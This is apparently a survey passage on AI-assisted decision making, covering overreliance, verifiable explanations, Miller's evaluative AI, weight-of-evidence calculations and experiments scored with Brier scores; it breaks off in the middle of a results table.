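The researchers varied the benefit of a correct answer by paying 114 people a bonus of 1 cent per correct answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. People overrelied less when the bonus was higher. The highlighted path had a larger effect than the bonus (2.47 against 0.93 on the scale of the researchers' statistical models).

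In the last experiment, people valued explanations more when they saved more effort. The 76 participants could earn 100 credits for solving a maze with only the AI's suggestion, or fewer credits for solving it with an explanation as well. They gave up about 17 more credits for the explanation in medium mazes than in small ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for written directions.

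These results show that explanations can reduce overreliance without a forcing step, but the conditions were favourable because the highlighted path was always accurate and always exposed a mistake, which real explanations seldom do. The researchers had earlier begun two studies in which people answered questions about Wikipedia passages with the AI's answer highlighted in the text, but stopped them early because the effect did not appear to be large. They later thought that even the long passages had been too easy, since many participants said they had just skimmed or searched them. They may be right, but researchers who judge a task's difficulty only after seeing the results can explain away almost any failure.

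### Explanations that let people verify an answer

Some explanations don't let a person check the AI's answer, however much effort they put in. Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it helps people verify the answer, and that verifying it must take less effort than solving the problem from scratch.

Someone who traces a highlighted path through a maze to an exit without hitting a wall knows that the exit is right, even if they know nothing about the AI. A loan officer can't check a prediction this way with a feature-based chart, which shows only how the system weighed the facts and could be identical for an applicant who repays and one who defaults.

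Fok and Weld compare the maze to a class of problems in computer science that are hard to solve but easy to check. One example is colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two linked points match. Finding such a colouring may take a very long search, but checking one only requires looking at each link once.

On this view, it matters little for a single decision whether an explanation accurately describes the AI's reasoning, although much of the research on explainable AI had aimed for that accuracy. A highlighted path would be just as useful if the AI had found the exit by another method and drawn the path afterwards.

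Small changes to the question can make an explanation useless. If the task is to say which of three exits has the shortest route, a path to one exit is not enough to check the answer. Fok and Weld expect that people would need to see the shortest path to each. People may also be able to verify only one of the possible answers. A valid path proves that a maze has a way out, but a path that hits a wall doesn't prove that there is none.

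A feature-based explanation can sometimes reveal a serious flaw, such as a lung cancer diagnosis based on a mark outside the lung. Fok and Weld give two reasons why this seldom improves decisions. The AI often makes mistakes for plausible reasons, so the explanation looks fine. It can also reach the right answer for a bad reason, and a person who notices the flaw may then reject a correct answer. Even someone who doesn't assume the answer is wrong still has to solve the problem from scratch.

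They support their argument with a table of 29 tasks from earlier experiments. In 24 of them, the explanations did not let people verify the answer. People achieved complementary performance in only three of these 24 tasks, and in each case they had also achieved it without explanations. In the other five tasks, the explanations did allow verification, and people achieved complementary performance in all five.

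The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, after the results were known. One of the five successes was the maze task, where the explanations were perfect. Another involved questions about Wikipedia, much like the studies that Vasconcelos and colleagues abandoned.

### Diagnosis, risk scores and sources

The argument gives different predictions for different uses of AI.

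In diagnosis, an explanation should help if it points an expert to something they can see. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) reports experiments in which factory workers looked for defective products and radiologists for lung lesions in X-rays. Both groups did better with a heatmap that marked the suspicious area than with the AI's score alone. A radiologist can look at the marked spot and judge whether it is a lesion, although an unmarked image does not prove that the lungs are healthy. A list of symptoms that fit several diseases, like the one in the study by Bussone and colleagues, gives a doctor much less to check.

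Explanations should help very little with risk scores. Nobody can verify that a defendant will be rearrested next year, because the outcome depends partly on events that have not happened yet. At best, an explanation might show that the system used the wrong date of birth or counted a conviction twice.

A cited source should help people check an AI's answer if it is trustworthy and states the answer directly. Fok and Weld's example is an encyclopedia entry that gives Albert Einstein's birthplace as Ulm. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) similarly concludes that sources make answers easier to verify, whereas explanations may only make an answer feel complete. Highlighted phrases in a film review also come from a real text, but they may not show whether the review is positive, because a review can praise the special effects and still end by calling the film terrible.

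Fok and Weld allow for degrees of verification, and information can be useful even when it proves nothing. A good confidence score, for example, helps people decide which answers to doubt, although it doesn't verify any of them. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) therefore measures how much an explanation could improve decisions beyond the information people already use. In one of its analyses, the case facts contained much information that people had not used, but the explanations added little by themselves.

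### What people need to know to spot a mistake

Even a useful clue helps only if the reader has some relevant knowledge. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making with Explanations*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) asked 26 people to think aloud as they worked with an AI. Half of them used census data to judge whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, and the other half guessed people's professions from short biographies. Each participant judged 16 cases alone and then the same 16 with the AI, which was right in 10 of them.

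Participants saw feature-based explanations for half the cases and example-based explanations for the other half. The example-based explanations showed the two most similar people in the AI's training data, with the AI's prediction and the correct answer for each.

Chen and colleagues identified three ways in which people came to override the AI:

- They had a strong feeling about the answer. One participant ignored a prediction about a truck driver because he knew that some truck drivers earn a lot.
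- They knew something about the features, and thought the AI had given one of them too much or too little weight.
- They saw signs that the AI was unreliable in this case.

| Average accuracy | No AI | Feature-based | Example-based | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Income** | 61.1% | 60.6% | 71.1% | 62.5% |
| **Profession** | 60.0% | 64.4% | 71.2% | 62.5% |

Examples led to complementary performance in both tasks, while feature-based explanations made people less accurate when the AI was wrong. Highlighted words drew attention away from the biography, and one participant described scanning the colours instead of reading. In the profession task, people with feature-based explanations switched from a correct answer to the AI's incorrect answer in 10 cases. In 4 of those cases, they followed the AI even though they had disagreed with the explanation.

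The examples gave people a much clearer warning. Participants saw wrong advice with examples in 78 cases. In 23 of these, the AI had also been wrong about both similar people, and participants reached the right answer in 20. When the AI had been right about both, they reached it in only 9 of 33 cases. People could see from the examples how the AI had done on similar cases without knowing how it worked, though the examples did not verify its current answer.

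In this small sample, two wrong examples never appeared beside correct advice, so seeing them was an unusually dependable sign that the advice was wrong. Most participants had experience with machine learning, and having to think aloud may have made them more careful. Chen and colleagues call their figures exploratory and cite an earlier study by Wang and Yin in which examples did worse than feature-based explanations.

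### How long people look at explanations

If people weigh whether checking is worth the effort, they should look longer when they have more reason to suspect a mistake. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) found this almost by accident in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* In their online study, 283 participants predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out, saw the AI's prediction and then made a final choice. The AI predicted correctly for 11 of the 15 students. Depending on the group, its prediction came either with no explanation or with highlighted data, a bar chart or a text, all of which gave the same information about the features.

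In 44.8 per cent of cases, participants spent less than five seconds on this step. The researchers had hidden an instruction in one explanation to test whether people were reading, and 87 per cent of those who saw it did not follow it. But the AI had agreed with every participant's first answer in that case, so they had little reason to read the explanation. Across the study, people took about half as long when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed.

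That is a sensible way to save effort. People's first answers were right 65.5 per cent of the time and the AI's about 73 per cent. If their mistakes were independent, an answer they agreed on would be right about 84 per cent of the time, but when they disagreed, the AI would be right only about 59 per cent of the time.

Yet reading for longer did not reliably lead to better judgement. People given text explanations spent the most time, about four times as long as people given no explanation. Among participants without experience of AI, those who read the texts switched to the AI's answer in 76.7 per cent of disagreements when it was right and 73.3 per cent when it was wrong. The texts persuaded them without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones, as Fok and Weld would expect of explanations that only list features. Participants with experience of AI were more selective, switching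 in 51.1 per cent of disagreements when the AI was right and 36.9 per cent when it was wrong. Spillner and colleagues had not planned these analyses, and they could not tell what people did with the extra time.

### When people undervalue a useful explanation

*Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026) found two situations in which people did not seek out explanations that would improve their decisions, although a purely rational person would. In the main experiment, participants acted as loan officers and decided on real $10,000 loans with the help of an AI's risk predictions. Given the choice, about 80 per cent chose to see the predictions, but only about 45 per cent chose to see explanations, according to *Explanations on Mute*, the Harvard Business School AI Institute's summary of the research.

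Participants whose bonus depended on repayment were more eager than others to see the prediction and more likely to avoid the explanation, especially if they knew the explanation might mention race or gender. This difference nearly disappeared when Chan replaced the demographic details with arbitrary ones. A cost-benefit account can explain this result if it counts guilt as a drawback of seeing the explanation. People may prefer not to learn that the AI penalises women or non-White borrowers, because they would then have to choose between fairness and the bonus.

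The second experiment is harder to explain in that way. Participants predicted whether a borrower had repaid a loan that an AI had labelled high risk. They could bid for a one-line explanation naming the main reason for the label. Then they learned that the borrower had spent their two-year employment gap on a training course, and they bid again. According to the experiment's plan in *Value of AI Explanations* (Chan, 2025), the AI had learned from data in which such gaps usually meant that someone had lost a job.

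The news about the course should have made the explanation more valuable, because only the explanation could show whether the gap was the main reason for the label. If it was, the participant now had grounds to distrust the label; otherwise the label was as credible as before. Yet people's bids for the explanation fell by 25.6 per cent on average.

Everyone bid without the information first, so some of the fall could be because people lost interest when asked the same question again. But bids rose by 23.7 per cent when Chan first walked people through the reasoning, which suggests that they had not seen what the explanation was for. Chan's bidders had to imagine what each possible explanation would mean before seeing it, whereas people in the maze experiments could feel how much work a highlighted path saved them.

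Vasconcelos and colleagues say that people act on the costs and benefits they perceive, so their account can accommodate mistakes of this kind. But it then predicts less, because a researcher has to find out what people believe an explanation is worth before predicting whether they will use it. The mistake also matters for complementary performance. Hemmer and colleagues list differences in information as one of its main sources, and these participants knew something that the AI did not. They were least willing to pay for the explanation when they could have learned from it whether to use that knowledge.

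## 2023: the proposal to weigh evidence instead of recommending

Fok and Weld asked what an explanation must contain for a person to check a recommendation with it. In the same year, Miller questioned whether systems should make recommendations. He argued that decision-support tools should let people choose which options to examine, then show them the evidence for and against each one. He called this hypothesis-driven rather than recommendation-driven support, and named his framework for it evaluative AI.

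Miller introduces the idea with two imaginary friends who both have good judgement. Bluster always gives an answer, even when unsure, and then defends it. Prudence asks what the other person is planning, offers evidence for and against that plan and any alternatives, and never gives an answer. When an audience of more than 100 people at a talk had to choose between the two, only three preferred Bluster. This is weak evidence for a design, because people's preferences do not always match what helps them. For example, some participants in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues liked highlighted text that did not improve their accuracy.

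### Fixation and control

Miller's case begins with fixation, which means looking for evidence that supports one option without considering the others. He argues that a recommendation encourages people to fixate on the AI's answer. People can also fixate on their own first idea and dismiss good advice, so he sees fixation as a cause of both overreliance and underreliance.

He cites a 2003 study by Rudolph of trainee anaesthetists. Trainees who fixated on their first idea did badly, and those who kept an open mind about every option did not do much better. The best decisions came from trainees who jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. This is a good reason to show people evidence against the option they favour, but a weaker reason to withhold a recommendation, because a person could treat the AI's answer as the early conclusion and test that.

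Miller also objects that recommendations take control away from the person. A doctor who disagrees with the AI's diagnosis can perhaps ask why it did not choose another, but the reply will give only reasons against the alternative, which Miller regards as persuasion. He somewhat overstates the problem when he says that such systems typically give no evidence against their own recommendation, since feature-based charts often include facts that count against it. But those charts do not show how well the same facts fit a different diagnosis.

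Control over a decision matters in its own right to the person who has to answer for it. Experiments are needed to test whether control also makes decisions more accurate, and Miller's position paper reports none on evaluative AI.

### How experts form and test ideas

Miller's remaining premise is that recommendations do not fit the way experts think. He draws on the philosopher Charles Peirce's account of abductive reasoning, which means finding a likely explanation for something observed. For example, a doctor notices a surprising symptom, thinks of diseases that could cause it, and looks for evidence for and against each. The doctor then settles on the disease that fits best, and reconsiders if new evidence turns up.

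The psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues described a similar process in their 2007 data/frame theory, which they based on studies of experts. A frame is a working idea of what is going on, such as "this patient has pneumonia". The expert uses it to decide which data to look for, such as a chest X-ray, and may adjust or replace the frame after seeing the data. Experts use intuition to narrow the possibilities to a few likely frames and then examine those one at a time.

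Miller is therefore wary of designs that try to suppress fast thinking. He cites a 2003 study in which intuition led to better diagnoses of stomach and bowel conditions than formal hypothesis testing did. Evaluative AI is meant to let experts start from a hunch and then help them test it.

An AI recommendation gives an expert something else to explain. A doctor trying to explain a patient's symptoms, for example, must also work out why the AI produced its answer and whether its reasoning was sound. Conventional explanations help only with the AI's answer, whereas Miller wants tools that help the doctor explain the symptoms.

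The theory he draws on describes experts, but he notes that the experiments in which people ignored explanations mostly tested members of the public with little at stake. Experts may already engage with explanations more than those participants did, and novices may have no useful hunch to start from.

### Six criteria and a skin-lesion interface

Miller proposes six criteria for good decision support, five of which he adapts from earlier research on decision making. The table compares conventional explainable AI with evaluative AI. "Partly" means the tool helps only with the option it recommends.

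| What the tool should help people do | Recommendation with explanation | Evaluative AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Options:** find options and narrow them down | No | Yes |
| **Possibilities:** identify what could happen under each option | Partly | Yes |
| **Judgement:** judge which outcomes are most likely | Partly | Yes |
| **Value:** identify the good and bad effects on those concerned | No | No |
| **Trade-offs:** weigh the options against each other | Partly | Yes |
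| **Understanding:** see how the tool works and when it fails | Yes | Yes |

These ratings are Miller's own judgements about the designs, not measurements. The "no" for value is a gap because a patient may care more about avoiding a scar than about a small difference in risk, and evidence about the diagnosis does not account for that preference.

His main example is an interface for diagnosing skin lesions. It lists seven possible diagnoses and prints three likely ones in bold, without indicating which is the most likely. When the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, a type of skin cancer, the screen shows that the lesion's colour, its position on the back, scarring and occasional bleeding support this diagnosis, while its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour count against it. The doctor can examine the other diagnoses in the same way before deciding.

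The bold type is still a form of advice. The doctor may never look at the four diagnoses in ordinary type, even if one of them is right, and would then be relying too much on a shortlist instead of a single answer. Miller suggests several other ways to present the options, such as showing the probability of each one, though he warns that people might fixate on the highest. The tool could also wait for the doctor to choose and step in only if there was strong disagreement.

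Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Visual Evaluative AI*, built a working version. The user uploads a magnified photograph of a lesion, picks one of seven diagnoses and sees how strongly each visual feature counts for or against it. For each feature, the tool marks the relevant part of the photograph and shows five other images with the same feature. In one version the features have medical names, such as "irregular streaks". In another, the software finds the features itself and labels them only with numbers, so the user has to work out from the images what "Feature 3" is.

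### When Miller would use it

Miller recommends evaluative AI for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where the person is accountable for the result and has time to explore the options. He accepts that Bluster may be more useful when little is at stake or time is short, and that recommendations may be best for decisions made at scale.

These conditions do not include the AI's accuracy. If an AI is much better than the doctor at a certain diagnosis, withholding its answer could harm patients, even when the decision is serious and rare. A doctor who is accountable for the outcome still has good reason to want the most reliable opinion available.

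### What cognitive forcing had tested

Miller presents evaluative AI as an improvement on cognitive forcing, but his description of the earlier designs is partly wrong. He writes that they give people the explanation but at first withhold the AI's decision. All three designs that Buçinca and colleagues tested showed the suggestion and the explanation together, after people clicked, gave a first answer or waited 30 seconds. His description is closer to Gajos and Mamykina's explanation-only design, although people in that design never saw a recommendation.

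Evaluative AI depends on people catching more of an AI's mistakes when they get its evidence without its answer. Neither the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues nor the one by Gajos and Mamykina tested this. The designs of Buçinca and colleagues reduced overreliance, but they held back the evidence along with the answer. In Gajos and Mamykina's experiment, people who saw only explanations made more accurate decisions than people without AI help, but the simulated AI never made a mistake.

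Miller's main criticism of cognitive forcing applies whether the explanation comes early or late. The explanation concerns only the AI's preferred answer, so a person considering another option gets no help with that option.

### Why would people read the evidence?

Miller acknowledges that people who ignore recommendations and explanations may ignore evidence too. He replies that evaluative AI gives people more control and follows a process they would use anyway. A recommendation interrupts that process, he argues, but he still calls the risk that people will ignore evidence "very real".

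The cost-benefit account of Vasconcelos and colleagues suggests a different answer. People who receive a recommendation can save effort by accepting it. Without one, they lose that shortcut, and reading the evidence may be easier than solving the problem alone. The learning results of Gajos and Mamykina fit this explanation. But people could find a new shortcut, such as choosing the option with the longest list of points in its favour.

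Bansal and colleagues had already tested two-sided explanations, which also gave reasons for the AI's second choice, and found no benefit beyond that of a confidence score. But participants could still see which answer the AI preferred, so the study did not test Miller's idea.

Miller predicts that many participants in experiments will choose tools that require less work than evaluative AI, even if they make worse decisions.

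### Earlier systems that criticised a person's plan

Systems that respond to a person's own proposal are much older than evaluative AI. In the early 1980s, a system called ATTENDING reviewed doctors' plans for anaesthesia and discussed their risks. Its designer, Perry Miller, wanted to avoid software that in effect told physicians how to practise medicine (*Medical Plan-Analysis*, 1983). Researchers called programs like ATTENDING critiquing systems. In *Introducing expert critiquing systems*, Hägglund (1993) describes them as systems that point out risks, improvements and alternatives after the user proposes a decision.

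*Critiquing* (Gertner, 1994) applied this approach to emergency surgery. In one example, a junior surgeon orders a CT scan for a patient who has been shot in the abdomen. An experienced colleague points out that an X-ray would give the same information faster, and that the surgeon should also check whether the bullet has reached the chest. Gertner's software was designed to give this sort of advice, but only when it found a significant problem. She expected doctors to accept it more readily than a program that gave orders. It could also allow for several reasonable treatments, where a conventional program would accept only one.

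Gertner's software generated its own recommendation, the plan it rated best, and compared the doctor's plan with it. In an evaluation of the underlying system, expert judges found the care that patients had received unacceptable in 14 of 97 cases, but rejected only 4 of the system's plans. A tool that did not identify a best plan could not have warned doctors that they were departing from a better one.

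There is some evidence that critiquing worked. In *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*, Guerlain, Smith and colleagues found that medical technologists made significantly fewer misdiagnoses with a critiquing system than with no support. The comparison does not show whether a direct recommendation would have helped them more.

Miller also cites *Designing Theory-Driven User-Centric Explainable AI* (2019), by Wang and colleagues, among the papers that urged researchers to start from how people make decisions. Fregosi, Natali and Cabitza later described a related design in *Judicial Protocols in Diagnostic AI*. They planned to show doctors two competing diagnoses with a persuasive argument for each. In one version, two separate systems take opposite sides. The doctor acts as a judge but, unlike a user of evaluative AI, does not choose which diagnoses to hear about.

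### Measuring the weight of evidence

A tool that presents evidence for and against an option needs some way to measure it. Miller lists several methods, including one called weight of evidence, which also goes back to Peirce and which the statistician I. J. Good later popularised. Alvarez-Melis, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2019), in *Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations*, proposed it as a way to explain the answers of machine-learning models. The weight that a feature x gives to an option h is

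woe(h | x) = log [P(x | h) / P(x | not h)]

P(x | h) is the probability of seeing the feature if the option is true, and P(x | not h) is the probability of seeing it if the option is false. A positive weight supports the option, a negative weight counts against it, and a zero weight means the feature makes no difference.

The weight shows how far the feature should change the odds, which are the probability that the option is true divided by the probability that it is false. By Bayes' rule,

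log [P(h | x) / P(not h | x)] = log [P(h) / P(not h)] + woe(h | x)

The left side is the logarithm of the posterior odds, which take the feature into account. The first term on the right is the logarithm of the prior odds, before anyone has seen the feature. With base-2 logarithms, a weight of +1 doubles the odds and a weight of −1 halves them.

Suppose 20 per cent of the lesions a clinic sees are basal cell carcinomas, and a new patient's lesion has the three features in the table. The numbers are invented.

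| Feature | Carcinomas with it | Other lesions with it | Ratio | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bleeds sometimes** | 60% | 15% | 4 | +2 |
| **Scarring** | 40% | 20% | 2 | +1 |
| **Asymmetric shape** | 20% | 40% | 0.5 | −1 |
| **All three together** | | | 4 | +2 |

The prior odds are 0.20 ÷ 0.80 = 0.25, and their logarithm is −2. Adding the total weight of +2 gives 0, which means even odds, or a 50 per cent probability. A doctor who overlooked the asymmetric shape would add +3 instead and get 67 per cent.

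The same total can lead to very different conclusions. If only 2 per cent of the clinic's lesions were carcinomas, the three features would raise the probability to just 8 per cent. An interface that shows a total of +2 without the prior odds could therefore alarm a doctor needlessly.

Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, see separating prior odds from evidence as an advantage. Widely used feature-based methods explain the final probability, which combines the two, and even experts tend to neglect how common a condition is. But when ten machine-learning practitioners tried the researchers' software, seven struggled with prior probabilities in the tutorial. Participants could still use the software to answer questions that depended on those probabilities. Two participants gave wrong answers after confusing a negative weight with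 a negative feature value.

That software explained why a model had chosen its answer over the alternatives, so it was still recommendation-driven. In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) instead calculated the weights for every option in a system for judging whether a house's price was low, medium or high. They also suggest that people should adjust the weights by how relevant they think each feature is. For example, if a skin-cancer tool gives a large weight to dense hair in the photograph, the doctor can treat that weight as zero.

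### Why the weights do not always add up

Adding the separate weights is guaranteed to give the right total only if the features are independent both when h is true and when it is false. If scratching causes both bleeding and scarring, a doctor who already knows that a lesion bleeds learns less from the scar than its weight of +1 suggests. A more general formula solves this by calculating the weight of scarring among lesions that bleed. But it requires many more probabilities, and each feature's weight can then depend on the order in which they are considered.

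A less obvious problem arises when there are more than two options. *The Myth of Modularity in Rule-Based Systems* (Heckerman and Horvitz, 2013), a paper from the 1980s that went online in 2013, illustrates it with three urns. One contains only white balls, another only black balls, and the third equal numbers of each. Someone picks an urn at random, draws a white ball, puts it back, and then draws a black one from the same urn. Only the mixed urn can produce both colours, so they must have picked that one.

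The separate weights capture none of this. The chance of drawing a white ball from the mixed urn is 50 per cent, and the average chance for the other two urns is also 50 per cent, so the white ball has a weight of 0 for the mixed urn. The same is true of the black ball. Adding the two weights leaves the probability of the mixed urn at one third, when it should be 100 per cent.

Draws from any particular urn are independent, but "not the mixed urn" covers two very different urns. A white ball rules out the black urn and so changes what to expect from the next draw. "Not melanoma" likewise covers six other diagnoses in Miller's example. Johnson (1985), in *Independence and Bayesian Updating Methods*, proved how restrictive the independence assumption is. Suppose exactly one of three or more options is true and, for each option, the pieces of evidence are independent both when it is true and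 when it is false. Then at most one piece of evidence can change the probability of any given option.

This affects Le and colleagues' three price categories. Their classifier assumes that features are independent within each category, which does not make them independent across the other two combined. They propose that, if all options are equally likely at the start, a system can pick the one with the highest sum of weights. An invented case with three equally likely diagnoses shows that this rule can fail:

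| Diagnosis | Chance of feature 1 | Chance of feature 2 | Sum of separate weights | Exact total weight | Probability given both features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 30% | 50% | −0.22 | +0.58 | 43% |
| **B** | 60% | 20% | −0.12 | +0.06 | 34% |
| **C** | 10% | 80% | −0.98 | −0.75 | 23% |

The features are independent within each diagnosis. Diagnosis A is the most likely and the evidence supports it, but the sum of the weights is negative for A and highest for B. The sums would mislead a doctor who relied on them, even though each weight was correct.

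One remedy is to compare two options at a time, so that "not h" becomes one specific alternative. For A against B, the weights of −1 and +1.32 add up to +0.32, which correctly favours A. This suits Miller's wish to let people compare any options they like, but seven diagnoses make 21 pairs. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues reduce the number of comparisons by ruling out groups, for instance bacterial diseases first and then every viral disease except flu. Since each group again mixes several diseases, adding the weights can still give the wrong answer.

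### The 2026 proposal to use argumentation

In August 2026, Yin, Miller and colleagues proposed a different basis for the framework in *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*. They use computational argumentation, which represents a problem as a network of arguments that support or attack one another. Each argument starts with a weight between 0 and 1, and each link has a weight for its influence. A formula then calculates each argument's final strength from its starting weight and the strength of its supporters and attackers.

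Their example has three layers. Symptoms such as a cough support or attack diagnoses such as viral pneumonia, and the diagnoses in turn support or attack treatments. When every argument starts at 0.5 and every link has full weight, antiviral drugs and antibiotics both score 0.40 and a bronchodilator, which opens the airways, scores 0.31. Weight of evidence, as Le and colleagues use it, connects each feature directly to each option. The network can also link pieces of evidence to each other and options to each other. A doctor who disagrees with a link or a weight can edit it and see how the scores change.

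Yin and colleagues set out seven principles that such a system should satisfy. For example, extra supporting evidence should never lower an option's rank, and two options with the same evidence should rank equally. Several existing formulas meet the principles about how evidence should affect a ranking, but it is unclear whether they also prevent a small change in the evidence from changing the whole ranking.

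The proposal lacks some of what weight of evidence offers. A strength of 0.40 does not mean that a treatment has a 40 per cent chance of working, and it has no direct link to how often a symptom occurs with a disease. The system also ranks the options, and people could fixate on the top one as they might on a recommendation, even though Yin and colleagues describe the ranking as the system's preferences and not a final decision.

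The paper contains no experiments and assumes a correctly built network. Yin and colleagues call the reliable extraction of arguments a "core bottleneck" and suggest that language models may help with it. They also warn that if users can change the network, some may add poor or misleading evidence, by accident or on purpose.

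## Testing evaluative AI, 2024 to 2026

Yin and colleagues have not tested their networks of arguments on people, but researchers have tested simpler versions of evaluative AI. Four experiments, three of which Miller co-authored, compared more conventional displays with ones that gave evidence but no recommendation. The results range from a modest benefit to none, and the differences may depend largely on how often the AI was wrong.

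### The Brier score

All four experiments report accuracy as a Brier score, which takes people's confidence into account. Glenn Brier proposed it in 1950 for checking weather forecasts. For a question with a yes or no answer, it is

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Here p is the probability that a person gives to "yes", and o is 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. Lower scores are better. Green and Chen subtracted the same squared distance from 1, so higher scores were better in their experiments.

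| Probability given to "yes" | Score if the answer is yes | Score if the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| **50%** | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| **70%** | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| **90%** | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| **100%** | 0 | 1 |

Suppose someone favours the correct answer on 70 per cent of questions. If they always give their answer a probability of 70 per cent, their Brier score will average 0.21. If they always say 90 per cent, it will average 0.25, which is no better than saying 50 per cent every time. A display can therefore improve people's Brier scores by reducing their overconfidence, even if it changes none of their answers.

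### House prices with evidence on every option

In *Towards the New XAI*, Le and colleagues asked 302 people recruited online to judge whether houses had a low, medium or high price. Participants saw six facts about each house, such as its age, location and quality of construction, and divided 100 points among the three prices according to how likely each one was. They worked with one of three displays:

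- **Recommendation.** The AI's answer, with bars showing the weight of evidence for and against it.
- **Explanation only.** The same bars, but without the AI's answer. Participants were left to guess which price the bars referred to.
- **Hypothesis-driven.** A list from which people could pick any of the three prices and see the evidence for and against it. The AI's answer stayed hidden.

Each person judged 12 houses. The researchers chose them so that the AI was wrong on six and was confident in half of its right answers and half of its wrong ones. They did not tell participants how often it was wrong. Anyone who got nine houses right earned a £2 bonus on top of £4, so just copying the AI would not earn the bonus.

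| | Recommendation | Explanation only | Hypothesis-driven |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Overreliance** | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| **Underreliance** | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |
| **Brier score** | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |
| **Time for the whole task** | 17.9 minutes | 18.6 minutes | 18.1 minutes |

The hypothesis-driven display significantly reduced overreliance and improved the Brier score compared with a recommendation, but it also significantly increased underreliance. It did not save time, although the researchers had expected it to.

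The middle column helps separate two changes that Miller's framework makes together. Hiding the AI's answer seems to account for the whole fall in overreliance, since people who saw only the explanation overrelied about as little as the hypothesis-driven group. But it also more than doubled underreliance, and adding labelled evidence on every price reversed most of that increase. People in the explanation-only group often ignored the bars and judged the house by its features, understandably, since they did not know what the bars were evidence for.

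The experiment had no group that saw both the AI's recommendation and the evidence on every price, so it does not show whether hiding the recommendation is necessary. It also had no group without AI, so it does not show how well participants would have judged the houses on their own.

In a rough signal detection calculation that counts agreeing with the AI as following it, sensitivity was 0.28 with a recommendation and 0.61 with the hypothesis-driven display. This is encouraging because it means people did not merely become more reluctant to agree. However, the hypothesis-driven group could not see the AI's answer, and even without using the AI, someone who knew a little about houses would agree with it more often when it was right than when it was wrong.

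The improvement in the Brier score is harder to interpret. Le and colleagues scored only the likelihood that people gave to their chosen answer, comparing it with 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. A person who gives 40 per cent to their preferred price therefore scores 0.36 if they are right and 0.16 if they are wrong. Lower scores are better, so an unsure person does better by being wrong. Someone who gave 50 per cent to their preferred price every time would have scored 0.25, which is better than the average in any of the three groups. Part of the improvement could therefore reflect a drop in misplaced confidence, which is useful, rather than people choosing the right price more often.

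### How accurate the AI can be before the benefit disappears

A display that reduces overreliance has an unusually good chance to help when the AI is wrong half the time. Readers can use the reported rates to estimate what would happen with a more accurate AI, if people behaved the same way.

For every 100 wrong answers from the AI, the hypothesis-driven display saved people from 20.6 that they would have accepted with a recommendation (73.9 − 53.3). For every 100 right answers, it cost them 6.6 (24.4 − 17.8). If q is the share of cases in which the AI is right, the gain and the loss are equal when

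(1 − q) × 20.6 = q × 6.6

which gives q = 20.6 ÷ 27.2, or about 76 per cent. Once the AI is right more often than that, people would make more correct decisions with a recommendation.

This is an upper limit, because a person who avoids the AI's wrong price can still choose the other wrong price. The last column of the table assumes that only half of the avoided mistakes become correct answers.

| AI is right in | Correct answers gained, at most | Correct answers lost | Net effect, at most | Net effect if half the avoided mistakes become correct answers |
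|---|---|---|---|---|
| **50 of 100 cases** | 10.3 | 3.3 | +7.0 | +1.8 |
| **75 of 100 cases** | 5.1 | 5.0 | +0.2 | −2.4 |
| **90 of 100 cases** | 2.1 | 5.9 | −3.9 | −4.9 |

On that assumption, the break-even point falls to about 61 per cent. The paper leaves some doubt about which figure is closer, because its text defines overreliance as giving the same wrong answer as the AI, but its formula counts every wrong answer people gave when the AI was wrong. If the researchers used the formula, 76 per cent is the exact break-even point, and the hypothesis-driven group got about 61 per cent of the houses right, compared with 54 per cent for the group with recommendations.

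The same calculation for cognitive forcing gave a break-even point of about 79 per cent, and the same caveats apply here.

### When the evidence itself is wrong

In a second experiment, 95 new participants did the same task and explained each choice in writing. The researchers kept it separate because having to give reasons is itself a form of cognitive forcing and could have changed the results of the main experiment. After discarding poor answers, they analysed 1,031 explanations.

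For 10 of the 12 houses, people with the hypothesis-driven display mentioned the evidence more often than either other group. Some also noticed when the evidence was inconclusive. One house had similar amounts of evidence for a low and a medium price, and a participant wrote that both were possible but that medium was "overall more balanced". People who saw only the AI's recommendation and the evidence on it had no such comparison to show them that the evidence was inconclusive.

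The display failed badly on another house. All the evidence supported a medium price, and there was strong evidence against a high one, but the correct answer was high. According to Le and colleagues, everyone who saw this evidence chose medium.

This failure follows from how the system works. The researchers used equal numbers of low-, medium- and high-priced houses, so the system's answer was in effect the price with the highest total weight of evidence. Anyone who chose the price with the most favourable bars would usually choose the hidden recommendation. The training encouraged this. In one practice example, people were told that they could be confident in a medium price because every piece of evidence supported it, although the instructions also included a warning that the evidence could be wrong.

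Hiding the recommendation therefore offers little protection when the evidence clearly favours one option. It helps most when the evidence is mixed and the AI is unsure.

### An experiment that found no improvement

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) is the only one of the four experiments without Miller as a co-author. Its 375 participants, all from Germany, estimated how likely each of four real people was to earn more than the median net income of €1,615 a month. They saw 20 facts about each person, including age, education, part-time work and smoking. Kornowicz limited the task to four people and offered a bonus of up to £6 for good estimates because Miller recommends evaluative AI for infrequent decisions with something at stake.

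The AI was a simple statistical model that was correct for 15 of the 20 people in the experiment. A method called SHAP produced a feature-based explanation, and the screen showed the facts for and against a high income in separate bar charts. Participants in a trial run had not understood these well, so Kornowicz had a language model, GPT-4o, describe the charts in words too.

In the evaluative group, people had to click one button to see the evidence for a high income and another to see the evidence against it. The evidence-only group saw both from the start.

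| Group | Brier score | Seconds per estimate |
|---|---|---|
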